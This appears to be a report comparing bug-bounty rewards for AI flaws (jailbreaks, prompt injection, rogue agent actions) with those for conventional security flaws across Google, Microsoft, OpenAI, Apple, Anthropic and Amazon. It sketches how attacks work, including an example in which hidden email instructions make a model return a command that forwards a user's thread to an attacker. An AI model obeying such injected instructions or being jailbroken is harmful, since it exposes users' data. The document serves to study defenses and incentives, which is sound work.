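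Payment also gives people a reason to report jailbreaks privately. Many already look for them as a hobby and post the results on social media, where anyone can copy them. And outsiders find problems that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic's public challenge turned up a universal jailbreak before the company used the tested system in its ordinary products, so the company had time to improve the system.

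The first argument against paying for jailbreaks is that so many are possible. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a group that tests new models against jailbreaks it already knows, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing it. Paying $7,500 for each of the 130 would cost a developer $975,000 for one model, more than Google paid for all AI flaws in 2025.

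In the same figures, the number fell by more than 90 percent over three models, which shows that developers can make progress. The figures don't show how harmful the remaining 11 were. On June 30, 2026, two weeks after 0DIN published its count, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

OpenAI argued in 2023 that such problems have no discrete fix, and it still excludes disallowed content from its safety rewards as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google also pays nothing for jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts part of OpenAI's argument, saying that making a model fully robust is probably impossible and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

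In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a side effect that patching a web flaw rarely has.

Another problem is that people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In a bounty without fixed questions, the company paying the rewards would also have to settle many such claims.

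These objections are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does. They apply less to a prize for a universal jailbreak on a few dangerous questions, because such a prize limits the number of winners and leaves less to argue about. But it doesn't solve the problem of repair, since another universal jailbreak may still exist after OpenAI pays someone $50,000 and retrains its safeguards.

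The prize still helps measure how much skilled work it takes to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic learned from 3,000 hours of failed attempts in 2024, and learned more when the next version lasted five days in public testing. It published both results, so outsiders could learn from them too. OpenAI's biology bounties may have produced equally useful evidence, but only OpenAI and people bound by its nondisclosure agreements have seen it.

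## Apple's and Amazon's rewards for AI systems

Apple publishes rewards for breaking into the servers that run its AI models, but none for making a model misbehave. Amazon does pay selected researchers to make its Nova models misbehave. Apple's smallest published reward for its AI servers, $50,000, is twice the largest reward Amazon announced for Nova.

### What Private Cloud Compute promises

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Models on the device handle simple requests, and the device sends harder ones to a server system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC). A messaging service can encrypt texts so that even the company carrying them can't read them. That doesn't work for an AI server, because the model has to read a request in order to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a post from June 2024, makes five promises instead. In plain terms:

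- The server uses a request only to answer it, and then deletes it.
- Technical barriers enforce the promises, so users don't have to rely on Apple's good behavior. For example, the servers run only software that Apple has signed.
- Apple's staff have no special way in. The servers don't allow remote logins, even to repair an outage.
- An attacker can't single out one person. Requests carry nothing that identifies the sender, and a relay run by another company hides the sender's internet address. Someone who broke into one server could read only a small portion of all requests and couldn't choose whose.
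- Outsiders can check these claims. Apple publishes the software, and a user's device refuses to send data to a server unless the server proves that it is running a published version. This proof is known as attestation.

### Rewards by the attacker's position

Apple added Private Cloud Compute to its bug bounty program on October 24, 2024. The table in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* bases each reward on where the attacker starts and what the attack achieves. The "trust boundary" separates the protected servers, which may read a request, from everything outside them.

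| Attacker's position | Result | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | A deployment or configuration mistake exposes data | $50,000 |
| Privileged network position | Runs unattested code | $100,000 |
| Privileged network position | Obtains a user's request, or other sensitive information about the user, outside the trust boundary | $150,000 |
| Remote | Obtains a user's request, or sensitive information about it, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
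| Remote | Runs any code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |

Apple still listed the same five amounts in October 2026.

A remote attacker needs only the ability to send a request, which every user has. An attacker in a privileged network position already controls part of the network that carries PCC's traffic, perhaps after breaking into other equipment in the data center.

Someone who reports that part of a user's request can leak outside Apple's protected servers can earn $250,000 if an attacker could cause the leak over the internet, $150,000 if the attacker would first need a foothold in the network, and $50,000 if the leak comes from a server that Apple configured badly. Even $50,000 is more than four times the $12,000 that Microsoft offered in April 2026 for a critical case of ordinary information disclosure in consumer Copilot.

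Apple pays four times as much for a remote attack that runs code as for one that obtains data, but when the attacker is inside the network, it pays a third less for running code than for obtaining data. Apple doesn't explain this, but the table's two rows about code describe different attacks. The $1 million attack gives the attacker's program every privilege on the server, presumably including access to each request that passes through. The $100,000 attack only gets unapproved code to run, and that code might not reach anyone's data.

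Unlike OpenAI's $172,000, Apple's $1 million doesn't include any bonuses. Apple says its standard bonuses, which are for flaws in beta software and ways around Lockdown Mode, a high-security setting on its devices, don't apply to PCC. It may still add a discretionary bonus for exceptional research. All the amounts in the table are maximums, and Apple also considers the quality of the report, the proof and the impact on users when deciding how much to pay.

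In 2024 Apple described the PCC rewards as "comparable to those for iOS", the iPhone's operating system. In October 2025 it doubled its top award for attacks on its devices to $2 million but left the PCC amounts unchanged, so the two are now less comparable.

### A $150,000 payment

Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for a vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute, as reported in Amir (2026), *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

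Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, which was a conventional software flaw. A program that prepares each server at startup did not properly check where it was writing files, so an attacker could write files with the highest privileges on the machine. Selmanaj used this, without manipulating a model, to redirect the server's monitoring data, including data about its AI work, to his own server.

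According to Apple's description of the flaw in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information". That description closely matches the $150,000 row of the table, so Selmanaj seems to have received the full published amount. That amount was 23 times what OpenAI paid Hacktron and about a sixth of what Google paid for all AI flaws in 2025.

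Selmanaj used Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs the PCC software, with minor changes, on a researcher's own Mac, so he didn't have to attack a working Apple server. The environment runs on any recent Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and includes demonstration models. Apple has also published the source code of some important components.

Apple gives researchers a copy of the system to break, which avoids much of the trouble that OpenAI's excluded forum caused Hacktron. The payment to Selmanaj also shows that Apple will pay a six-figure sum for an attack demonstrated only in the simulation.

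### Flaws in the model's behavior

Apple doesn't mention prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful output or model theft in its reward categories. It pays the PCC rewards for reaching a user's data or running code on the server, and the quality of the model's answers doesn't affect the amount.

Apple could still pay for an AI vulnerability. Under its guidelines, it considers any issue with a security impact on users, even one outside the published categories. An email with hidden instructions that made an Apple assistant send the user's photos to a stranger would have such an impact. But Apple has published no price for this kind of attack. The nearest is a maximum of $100,000 for an attack that obtains sensitive data through a malicious iPhone app rather than an email.

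Under a literal reading of Apple's rules, some prompt injections might even qualify for $250,000. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email thread, and the device sends the thread to PCC. One email contains hidden instructions that make the model return a command for the device to forward the whole thread to the attacker. The attacker is remote, and the content of the user's request has left the trust boundary.

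Apple would probably disagree, because it introduced the rewards for flaws that break PCC's fundamental guarantees, and in this example the server didn't break any of them. It ran published software, answered only the user's device and deleted the request. The user still lost the emails because PCC protects a request from Apple and from intruders but can't stop a model from following bad instructions inside the request.

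A jailbreak is even less likely to earn a reward. Apple requires an exploitable security bug that could threaten users in the real world, and getting a model to write forbidden content for the person who asked doesn't obviously meet that condition. But Apple, unlike Google, hasn't listed jailbreaks as ineligible.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Apple's AI servers used to run only on its own chips, in its own data centers. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the most demanding work, including tasks in which a model uses software tools, would run on Google Cloud. The servers there have NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple also used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its own newest models.

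The move makes the scope of the bounty less clear. Apple makes the same five promises for the Google servers and says it treats every component, from the firmware up, as part of the system it has to protect. But in its bounty guidelines, Apple tells researchers to report flaws in third-party hardware, software and services to whoever makes them. If a flaw in an Intel processor exposed users' requests, the exposure would fit Apple's table, but the flaw itself would be excluded. Intel might be the only company that would reward the researcher for reporting it.

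A weakness that Apple's models share with Gemini could be even harder to match to a reward program. Apple has not published a reward amount for it, and Google's AI program pays for flaws in Google's own products.

Apple promised to give researchers tools for the new servers and access to live ones in a special research mode through the bounty program, which would go further than the simulation on a Mac. It said details of the research program would follow later in 2026, but Apple's research blog had no newer post about PCC as of October. The new servers were also due to gain their full protections gradually over the summer, so early testers may have found gaps that Apple already knew about.

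### Amazon's bounty for Nova

Amazon opened a private bounty for selected AI models and applications in November 2025, starting with a live event at its office in Austin, Texas. The best-known targets are its Nova models. Amazon uses them in products such as the voice assistant Alexa and sells access to them through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Amazon offered $200 to $25,000 and listed three areas of interest:

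- prompt injections and jailbreaks that affect security
- model vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit in the real world
- ways a model might unintentionally help with harmful activities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

CyberScoop noted that the program covers weaknesses common to most generative AI systems. However, few of those systems' developers pay for reports of all these weaknesses. Google, for example, pays nothing for reports of the kind of answers in the third area.

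Amazon's announcement doesn't list a reward for each type of flaw. The largest reward is 125 times the smallest, and a researcher who gets Nova to answer part of a question about chemical weapons can't tell from the announcement whether the reward would be closer to the top or the bottom of that range. OpenAI's $50,000 biology prize is twice Amazon's maximum, but it requires a universal jailbreak. Amazon doesn't state such a condition, so it may pay something for partial results, whereas under a single prize like OpenAI's, payment for them is at the company's discretion.

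Only people Amazon invites can take part in its private program. The Austin event brought together professional researchers and university teams from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition Amazon sponsors. Amazon planned to invite more security researchers and academic teams to a continuous version in early 2026. It is unclear whether Amazon has changed the reward range since then, or how much the program has paid.

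The results in the announcement come from Amazon's older public bounty, which anyone can join. That program had produced more than 30 valid findings in Amazon's AI applications and paid over $55,000 for them, or roughly $1,800 each. This is about three times the average payment from OpenAI's security program in spring 2026, but far below $25,000.

Amazon gives far more money to the university teams. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* offered up to ten teams $250,000 each, plus credits for its cloud services, for the competition that ran from December 2025 to October 2026. Winning teams could share another $700,000 in prizes. With ten teams, the grants and prizes would total $3.2 million, 58 times what the public bounty had paid for AI flaws. The grants support months of work, and the theme was trustworthy software agents, so not all of the money went toward finding flaws in Nova. But a student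 with a good idea for attacking a model could have had a better chance of being paid through a sponsored team than through the public bounty.

### Four programs for one family of models

It is hard to know where to report a flaw in Nova because so many products use it. An attack might work in a shopping assistant, in Alexa and in software another company has built on Bedrock, and Amazon has a different program for each.

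| Where the flaw is | Program | Published reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nova models and selected applications, tested by invited researchers | Private AI bounty | $200 to $25,000 |
| AI applications on Amazon's website | Public bounty, under "Gen AI Apps" | Up to $25,000 for the program as a whole |
| Alexa and Echo devices | Devices and Services bounty | Set by its own guidelines |
| AWS cloud services, presumably including Bedrock | AWS disclosure program | None at launch |

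The Stack reported the $25,000 maximum for the public bounty when AWS launched its disclosure program. If that figure still holds, Amazon offers the same maximum for a flaw in an AI model as for an ordinary flaw in its shop. Amazon's device policy covers Alexa, products such as the Kindle, and the cloud services behind them.

The row for AWS matters most to businesses that build on Nova. On HackerOne, AWS invites reports about its cloud services and sends people with concerns about Amazon's shop or devices to the public bounty. The Stack found that the AWS disclosure program had no public bounty when it started. People who submit flaws may be invited to a private AWS program, but they can't know that in advance. A researcher who finds a way for one Bedrock customer to read another's prompts may therefore find no published reward, although the flaw could do more harm than any jailbreak of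 Nova.

Amazon's announcement also gives no clear price for some model failures. Amazon says outside testers can reveal biases and unexpected behavior, but it lists neither among its three areas of interest. It doesn't list model theft either, unless it counts theft as a model vulnerability with real-world potential.

It is unclear whether Meta, which develops the Llama models, or xAI, which develops Grok, publishes reward amounts specifically for AI flaws.

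## How AI rewards compare with web, cloud, browser and phone rewards

Amazon is unusual in paying the same maximum, $25,000, for an AI flaw and an ordinary flaw in its shop. Google's highest reward for a phone flaw is 75 times its highest base reward for an AI flaw, mostly because the two rewards are for different kinds of harm. When an AI flaw and a conventional flaw expose the same private messages, Google's published rewards can differ by as little as a third.

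### Google's highest rewards

Google's programs have different bonuses, so the table compares the highest rewards before any bonus.

| Program | Flaw that earns the most | Highest reward | Date | Multiple of the AI reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Rogue action in a flagship product | $20,000 | October 2025 | 1 |
| Web | Running code on one of Google's more sensitive servers | $101,010 | February 2025 | 5 |
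| Chrome | Full chain of flaws that breaks out of the browser | $250,000 | Spring 2026 | 12.5 |
| Cloud | Full control of any customer's project | $250,000 | November 2026 | 12.5 |
| Android | Takeover of a Pixel phone's security chip, with no action by the victim | $1,500,000 | Spring 2026 | 75 |

The web figure is the oldest and may have changed. In February 2025, the bonus for an exceptional report raised it by half, to $151,515. Google has since reduced its multiplier for excellent reports to 1.2, so the total would now be $121,212 if the base reward hasn't changed.

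The cloud figure is the newest. In March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had the same $101,010 maximum as the web program. Google has since added a higher tier, Root-in-Cloud, which Arghire (2026) reported on November 2 in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*. To earn the reward, a researcher must show full administrative control over arbitrary customers' projects without prior access to them. According to Sugue (2026), in *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000*, the attack can't depend on stolen passwords or on anything the victim does. Few indirect prompt injections would meet that condition, because most work only after someone asks an assistant to read the hostile text.

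Google will also consider the new tier for flaws that let an attacker run code in Borg, the infrastructure behind its own services. It previously paid less for such flaws. brutecat's *StubZero* describes two attacks, three months apart, that ran code in Google Cloud's production environment and earned $148,337 in total. VPNCentral's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability* put the reward for the first attack at $60,000. That is twice the AI program's maximum reward for a single report, including bonuses.

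Chrome's $250,000 reward is for a full chain. The browser runs each web page inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain any damage, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and at least one more to get out. Google adds a bonus of $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a defense against a common type of memory error, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. With the bonus, a researcher could earn about $500,000, or 25 times the base reward for a rogue action. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid rewards of $250,000 for full chains in 2025.

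The Android maximum is for attacks on the Titan M2, a security chip in Google's Pixel phones. The attack must work without a click and be persistent, meaning the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts. Without persistence, the maximum is $750,000, according to SecurityWeek.

Google also offers up to $375,000 for extracting data from a phone's secure element, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026). This is 25 times the $15,000 it pays for data exfiltration through Gemini. A secure element is hardware designed to protect a few secrets even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone. Gemini, by contrast, has to read a user's emails to be useful, and it reads strangers' text alongside them.

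### Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI

As of November 28, 2026, Microsoft offered up to $100,000 in its cloud programs and up to $250,000 in its programs for endpoints (such as PCs) and software that customers run themselves. Copilot's maximum in April was $30,000 for conventional flaws and $8,000 for AI flaws. The cloud maximum is 12.5 times the maximum for AI flaws, and the endpoint maximum is about 31 times as much.

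The $250,000 is probably for Hyper-V, which separates virtual computers running on the same machine. Microsoft first offered that amount for Hyper-V in 2017. The $100,000 is probably for Microsoft's identity services, which handle sign-ins and have had that maximum since 2018. A flaw in either can affect many customers at once. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, is also in the cloud group, so its maximum can't exceed $100,000.

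Microsoft's maximum reward for .NET, a set of tools for building software, is closer to Copilot's. It had risen to $40,000 by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. That is a third more than Copilot's overall maximum and five times the maximum for AI flaws in Copilot.

Since October 2025, Apple has offered up to $2 million before bonuses for a chain of iPhone flaws comparable to the most sophisticated spyware attacks. It offers half as much, $1 million, for running code on its AI servers, a much smaller gap than at Google or Microsoft. But both of Apple's rewards are for breaking conventional software, so they don't show how its rewards for AI flaws compare with those for conventional ones.

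The ratio of OpenAI's security rewards to its AI rewards depends on the type of AI failure. Its $100,000 base reward for an exceptional security flaw is about 13 times the $7,500 maximum in its safety program, which covers hijacked agents, but only twice the $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak on biology. That prize exceeds the $30,000 limit for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, so OpenAI may pay more for a way to get forbidden biology answers than for a way to break into customers' accounts.

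### What a single browser flaw earns

A $250,000 maximum gives a misleading picture of Chrome, because most reports describe one flaw rather than a full chain. Gangwar listed these amounts in October 2026:

| Flaw in Chrome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Memory corruption, base amount | $2,000 |
| Medium-severity flaw unrelated to memory | $2,000 |
| Logic error in V8, the engine that runs websites' JavaScript | $4,000 |
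| Controlled read in the browser, graphics or network process | $4,000 |
| Escape from V8's own sandbox | $5,000 |
| Write or use-after-free in the process that displays pages | Up to $8,000 |
| Controlled write | Up to $20,000 |

A controlled read lets an attacker choose which part of the program's memory to read, and a controlled write lets the attacker choose which part to change. A use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who puts new data there before the program uses it again may be able to take over the program.

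These rewards are no higher than Google's AI rewards, and most are much lower. In December 2025 Google offered up to $20,000 for breaching the security boundaries around Chrome's AI agent. Of the rewards above, only the one for a controlled write can reach that amount, and a controlled read earns a fifth of it. A controlled read and a breach of the agent's boundaries can both expose private data, but a malicious page that takes over the agent may be able to act in the victim's accounts immediately, while an attacker with a controlled read still has to find something valuable in memory.

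Google paid $25,000 for a critical use-after-free flaw in Chrome reported on March 27, 2026 (Google, 2026), but its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for another, reported on August 8. Google cut its standard Chrome rewards between the two dates, and the flaws may also have differed in how easily an attacker could exploit them.

The base reward for a rogue action in Gemini is eight times the second payment. A researcher who could find either flaw would have had good reason to choose Gemini that summer, though anyone able to build a full Chrome exploit chain would have had a much better reason to work on Chrome.

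### One private message, several prices

The fairest comparison uses the same harm in the same product, such as an attacker reading someone's private messages in Google Chat. Google's February 2025 rules put Chat in the second-highest product tier. The AI program pays the same for data exfiltration in its flagship and standard tiers, so the AI reward doesn't depend on which of those two contains Chat.

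With an ordinary report of good quality, Google's tables give these amounts:

| How the attacker gets the messages | Base reward | Multiple of the AI reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the victim's assistant send them | $15,000 | 1 |
| Chat fails to check who is asking, and the messages count as confidential | $20,000 | 1.3 |
| Chat fails to check who is asking, and the messages count as especially sensitive | $50,000 | 3.3 |
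| Hostile code runs in the victim's browser while they use Chat | $15,000 | 1 |

The second row is the closest match for most messages. Google groups confidential user information with personal data such as a saved home address, and pays more for especially sensitive personal data. In the AI table, the reward for data exfiltration doesn't rise with the sensitivity of the data, so the gap between the two tables is widest for the most damaging leaks.

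The ratio is the same for many less important products. In February 2025, Google paid $13,337 for a missing access check that exposed a saved address on one of its ordinary sites. Its AI program pays $10,000 for data exfiltration in its lowest tier, so the ratio is 1.3 if the site's AI features belong in that tier.

Google Cloud has a separate reward table. In March 2025 Google paid $25,000, or 1.7 times the AI reward, for a conventional flaw that gave read-only access to another customer's data in its most important cloud products. The reward fell to $13,337, less than the AI reward, if the attacker needed an existing role in the victim's project to gain read access to all of it.

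Microsoft's Copilot reward table covered both kinds of flaw, which allows a stricter comparison. In April 2026, reporting a missing access check that let an attacker steal a Copilot conversation could earn $20,000, compared with $8,000 for a zero-click prompt injection with the same result and $4,000 for one that needed a click.

Even within one table, the ratio depends on which conventional flaw the attacker uses. If the conversation leaked from a badly configured storage account, the maximum consumer Copilot reward was $12,000, or 1.5 times the maximum for an AI flaw. The Microsoft 365 Copilot table from earlier in the year had a maximum of $8,000 for both the storage flaw and the AI flaw.

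OpenAI's safety program pays up to $7,500 for a prompt injection that steals data through an agent. The company's maximum for a critical conventional flaw in a core product is four times as high, at $30,000. The gap was probably much smaller before November 2026, because OpenAI seems to have usually paid no more than about $6,500 for a critical flaw until then.

For the theft of ordinary private data, a conventional flaw tends to earn one to five times as much as an AI flaw. The larger multiples in the earlier comparisons come mainly from attacks that take over a server, a security chip or a whole cloud project, which a prompt injection against one person's assistant doesn't normally do.

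### A resemblance to cross-site scripting

The last row of the Google Chat table describes cross-site scripting, in which a site displays an attacker's text without making it safe. The victim's browser then runs the text as code, which can do whatever the victim can do on that site.

An indirect prompt injection also makes a system mistake someone else's content for commands, and it too usually requires the victim to open something first.

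Google pays almost the same for rogue actions, a type of AI flaw, as for cross-site scripting. In February 2025 it paid $20,000 for cross-site scripting in its most important web products and $15,000 in the next tier. In October it set the same amounts for rogue actions, with $20,000 for flagship products and $15,000 for standard ones. Microsoft also put AI flaws in the same price band as cross-site scripting in both Copilot reward tables.

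Neither company has said that it used cross-site scripting as a model. Google's amounts could match by chance, because it uses a small set of round figures in many of its tables. Still, the two companies pay very different amounts but arrived at the same ranking, and the similarity between the attacks is a plausible reason.

Engineers can fully repair a case of cross-site scripting by making the site treat the attacker's text as plain text, but they can't do the same for a prompt injection.

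### Reach, reliability and user interaction

A missing access check can affect far more people than a prompt injection. If a messaging service with a million users lacks an access check, an attacker can write a short program that requests each user's messages in turn and copies them all, without any user having to do anything.

A prompt injection has to reach each person separately. Suppose the attacker emails all million users, half the emails get past the spam filter, a fifth of the recipients ask an assistant to read the message, and the assistant follows the injected instructions 30 percent of the time. The attack then works on 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 30,000 people. The access flaw has about 33 times as many victims.

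If Google set rewards only by the number of victims, it would pay about $600 for a prompt injection in this example, compared with $20,000 for the access flaw. It actually offers $15,000 for the prompt injection. The amount of data each victim loses may explain some of the difference. The access flaw exposes only messages, but a prompt injection against an assistant connected to someone's email, calendar and files can expose all three.

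The 30 percent in the example measures reliability. Under its Android rules, Google also considers reliability when setting the reward for an exploit, along with whether the exploit works on many devices and whether the user could notice it.

Google's other tables give a rough idea of how much a reward falls when an attack needs user interaction. In 2025 Google offered up to $500,000 for taking over the Titan M chip without persistence or a click from the user, but $300,000 if the attack started from an app on the phone. The second attack was worth 40 percent less, partly because the attacker would first have to get the app onto the phone.

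In the web program, Google lowers the reward to the next amount in its table if an attack needs significant interaction by the victim, so a $5,000 reward becomes $3,133.70. The amount below $20,000 is $15,000, which is probably what a missing access check in Google Chat would earn if the attack needed such interaction. The AI program also pays $15,000 for data exfiltration. The difference between $20,000 and $15,000 may therefore simply be Google's usual reduction for user interaction, although the company hasn't explained it that way.

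User interaction can't account for all of the difference in Microsoft's rewards, because its $8,000 reward was already for a zero-click attack. Reach and reliability might explain the rest, but Microsoft's severity classification mentions neither.

### What Google paid at its live events

Published prices don't show what researchers receive. Google gave the number of reports and the total rewards for each of its four live hacking events in 2025, which allows a partial check. The averages in the last column are calculated from those figures.

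| Event | Targets | Reports filed | Total rewards | Average per filed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April | AI | More than 70 | More than $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June | Cloud | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | Not stated | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City, October | Several, including AI, Android and cloud | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

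Cloud reports averaged slightly more than twice as much as AI reports, but the AI event's average was higher than those in Las Vegas and Mexico City. The Mexico City average may have risen since, because Google's March 2026 review described that total as the amount paid "to date".

Google was paying more for AI reports than it had at its 2023 event for language models, where 35 reports earned an average of about $2,500. The Tokyo average was also high for the time, at 43 percent of the $13,337 maximum in the Abuse VRP, which then handled AI flaws. The Sunnyvale average was 12 percent of the cloud program's $101,010 maximum. Google may have paid for some Tokyo reports under its security table, which had higher rewards, or added bonuses for the event.

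Over the whole year, AI flaws accounted for about 5 percent of the $17.1 million that Google paid. SecurityWeek listed the totals for its other programs:

| Program | Paid in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $3.7 million | 22% |
| Cloud | $3.5 million | 20% |
| Android and Google devices | $2.9 million | 17% |
| AI | $890,000 | 5% |
| Abuse, excluding AI | $482,000 | 3% |
| Open-source software | $327,000 | 2% |

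The remaining $5.3 million presumably includes the rewards for ordinary web flaws. One Chrome researcher earned $811,000, almost as much as all the people who reported AI flaws combined.

AI's small share could mean that Google paid little for each AI flaw, that few people looked for such flaws, or that few of their reports qualified. Google hasn't published how many AI reports it received or rewarded in 2025, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply.

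### Filed reports and valid flaws

The live-event averages have a similar problem. They divide the rewards by all the reports researchers filed, including those that earned nothing, so the average payment for a valid flaw is at least as high as these figures and could be much higher.

The difference can even reverse the comparison between AI and cloud flaws. Suppose 40 percent of the reports in Tokyo were valid and 90 percent of those in Sunnyvale. These percentages are invented:

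- In Tokyo, 28 valid reports would have earned an average of $400,000 ÷ 28 = $14,286.
- In Sunnyvale, 117 valid reports would have earned an average of $1,600,000 ÷ 117 = $13,675.

The average valid AI flaw would then have earned more than the average valid cloud flaw. A gap that wide isn't especially likely, because Google invites the participants to both kinds of event and most are skilled. But AI reports could well fail more often, since an injection that worked for the researcher may not work when an analyst tries it.

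Google's cloud program shows how much the average reward depends on the mix of reports. The program processed 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid about $3.5 million, or $2,000 per report. If both figures include the Sunnyvale event, the other 1,644 reports earned about $1.9 million, or less than $1,200 each on average, and the average report from the event earned about ten times as much. The invited researchers were probably better, and the public sends in many more reports that earn nothing.

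AI tools have made the average payment per filed report even less informative. Google Cloud told Sugue that its number of valid reports had been stable for 18 months while the total had "grown tremendously". If a company pays $1 million for 200 valid flaws among 1,000 reports, it pays an average of $1,000 per filed report and $5,000 per valid one. If researchers then send another 1,000 reports, none of them valid, the average per filed report falls to $500 while the average per valid report stays at $5,000.

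Chrome's 2024 average of roughly $10,000 counted only valid reports, and the $590.95 average in OpenAI's security program covers only reports that earned a reward, so neither can be compared with the $5,700 from Tokyo.

### All six companies

The table gives each company's highest rewards before bonuses and its reward for one common AI attack. The ratio is the highest conventional reward divided by the highest AI reward.

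| Company | Theft of a user's data by indirect prompt injection | Highest reward for any AI failure | Highest reward for a conventional flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $15,000 in main products (October 2025) | $20,000, rogue action (October 2025) | $1,500,000, Pixel security chip (spring 2026) | 75 |
| Microsoft | Up to $8,000 in consumer Copilot (April 2026) | $30,000, inference manipulation in Dynamics 365 (September 2026) | $250,000, endpoint programs (November 2026) | 8 |
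| OpenAI | Up to $7,500 (2026) | $50,000, universal jailbreak on biology (July 2026) | $100,000, exceptional flaw (November 2026) | 2 |
| Apple | None published | None published | $2,000,000, iPhone attack (October 2025) | Unknown |
| Anthropic | None published | Reportedly $35,000, universal jailbreak on biology (2026) | No maximum published | Unknown |
| Amazon | Between $200 and $25,000 (November 2025) | $25,000 (November 2025) | $25,000, public bounty (older figure) | 1 |

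The ratios depend heavily on what each company makes. OpenAI doesn't sell phones, so it has no counterpart to Google's $1.5 million phone reward. If only Google's web program is compared, Google's ratio falls from 75 to 5. Amazon's ratio of 1 leaves out its cloud division, which had no public bounty when it launched its disclosure program.

The column for AI failures also mixes jailbreaks with flaws that harm a user's data or account. OpenAI's $50,000 reward is for a jailbreak, which would earn nothing at Google. If the comparison included only flaws that harm a user's data or account, OpenAI's ratio would rise from 2 to 13. Eligibility also differs, since only approved researchers can compete for the biology jailbreak prizes, while anyone can report a rogue action to Google.

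Rewards for reporting attacks that steal a user's data are the easiest to compare, but even these have different conditions. For an excellent report of a zero-click attack, Google pays $18,000, more than twice Microsoft's $8,000. If the victim has to click once, Google's reward could be four times Microsoft's.

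## What happens when a vendor raises or cuts its rewards

The best evidence that researchers respond to differences in rewards comes from Google, which raised the rewards in its main bounty program by up to 200 percent in July 2024. It then received many more reports of flaws in its most important products, but only somewhat more reports overall. AI tools have since made flaws much easier to find and report, and several vendors have cut routine rewards or limited submissions.

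### Google's increase of July 2024

The program covers Google's websites and apps, and its rewards had barely changed since 2013. For the most important products, the maximum rose from $31,337 to $101,010, and the reward for cross-site scripting rose from $7,500 to $20,000. Rewards for the least important products hardly changed.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal records to study the results. It counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, excluding flaws found through grants and live events, which Google often aims at top researchers. For comparison, it used Google's abuse and open-source programs, where rewards had stayed similar since 2022.

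Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. Suppose a vendor receives 100 valid reports a year at $1,000 each and then doubles the reward. An elasticity of 0.2 would mean 20 percent more reports, or 120 a year, and an elasticity of 1.5 would mean 250.

| Flaws | Change in number per month | Change in average reward | Elasticity |
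|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| High merit (an exceptional report) | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |
| Most important products | About +900% | About +124% | 7.24 |

The percentages in the last row follow from other figures in the paper and are based on very few flaws, roughly six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for that elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4, so the response was probably strong, but its size is very uncertain. The interval for high-merit reports, 0.36 to 5.39, includes values well below 1.

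The low figure for severe flaws is harder to explain, because Google presumably wants reports of severe flaws most. Google's reviewers rate severity by what the attack does, but the largest reward increases were for particular products, so researchers may have moved to those products. The share of flaws in Google's ordinary applications, two tiers below the top, fell by about half.

The rise in the overall number of reports is also less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found a clear one for flaws in the most important products, but not for all flaws together. When they removed cloud flaws, about 40 percent of the program's total, the overall increase disappeared. Google launched a separate cloud program that October, and the publicity may have attracted some of the additional reports.

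Another problem is that the study measures price by the average amount Google paid, which rises when Google raises its rewards but also when researchers report more valuable flaws. In the two comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76 percent even though their reward tables had hardly changed.

Based on the average rewards before and after the change, Google's monthly spending on these flaws rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase comes to roughly $11,500 for each of the 13 additional flaws, which includes the extra money Google paid for flaws it would have received anyway.

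### Who found the additional flaws

The number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same, but a small group of newcomers found far more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Researchers already in the program also found more high-value flaws.

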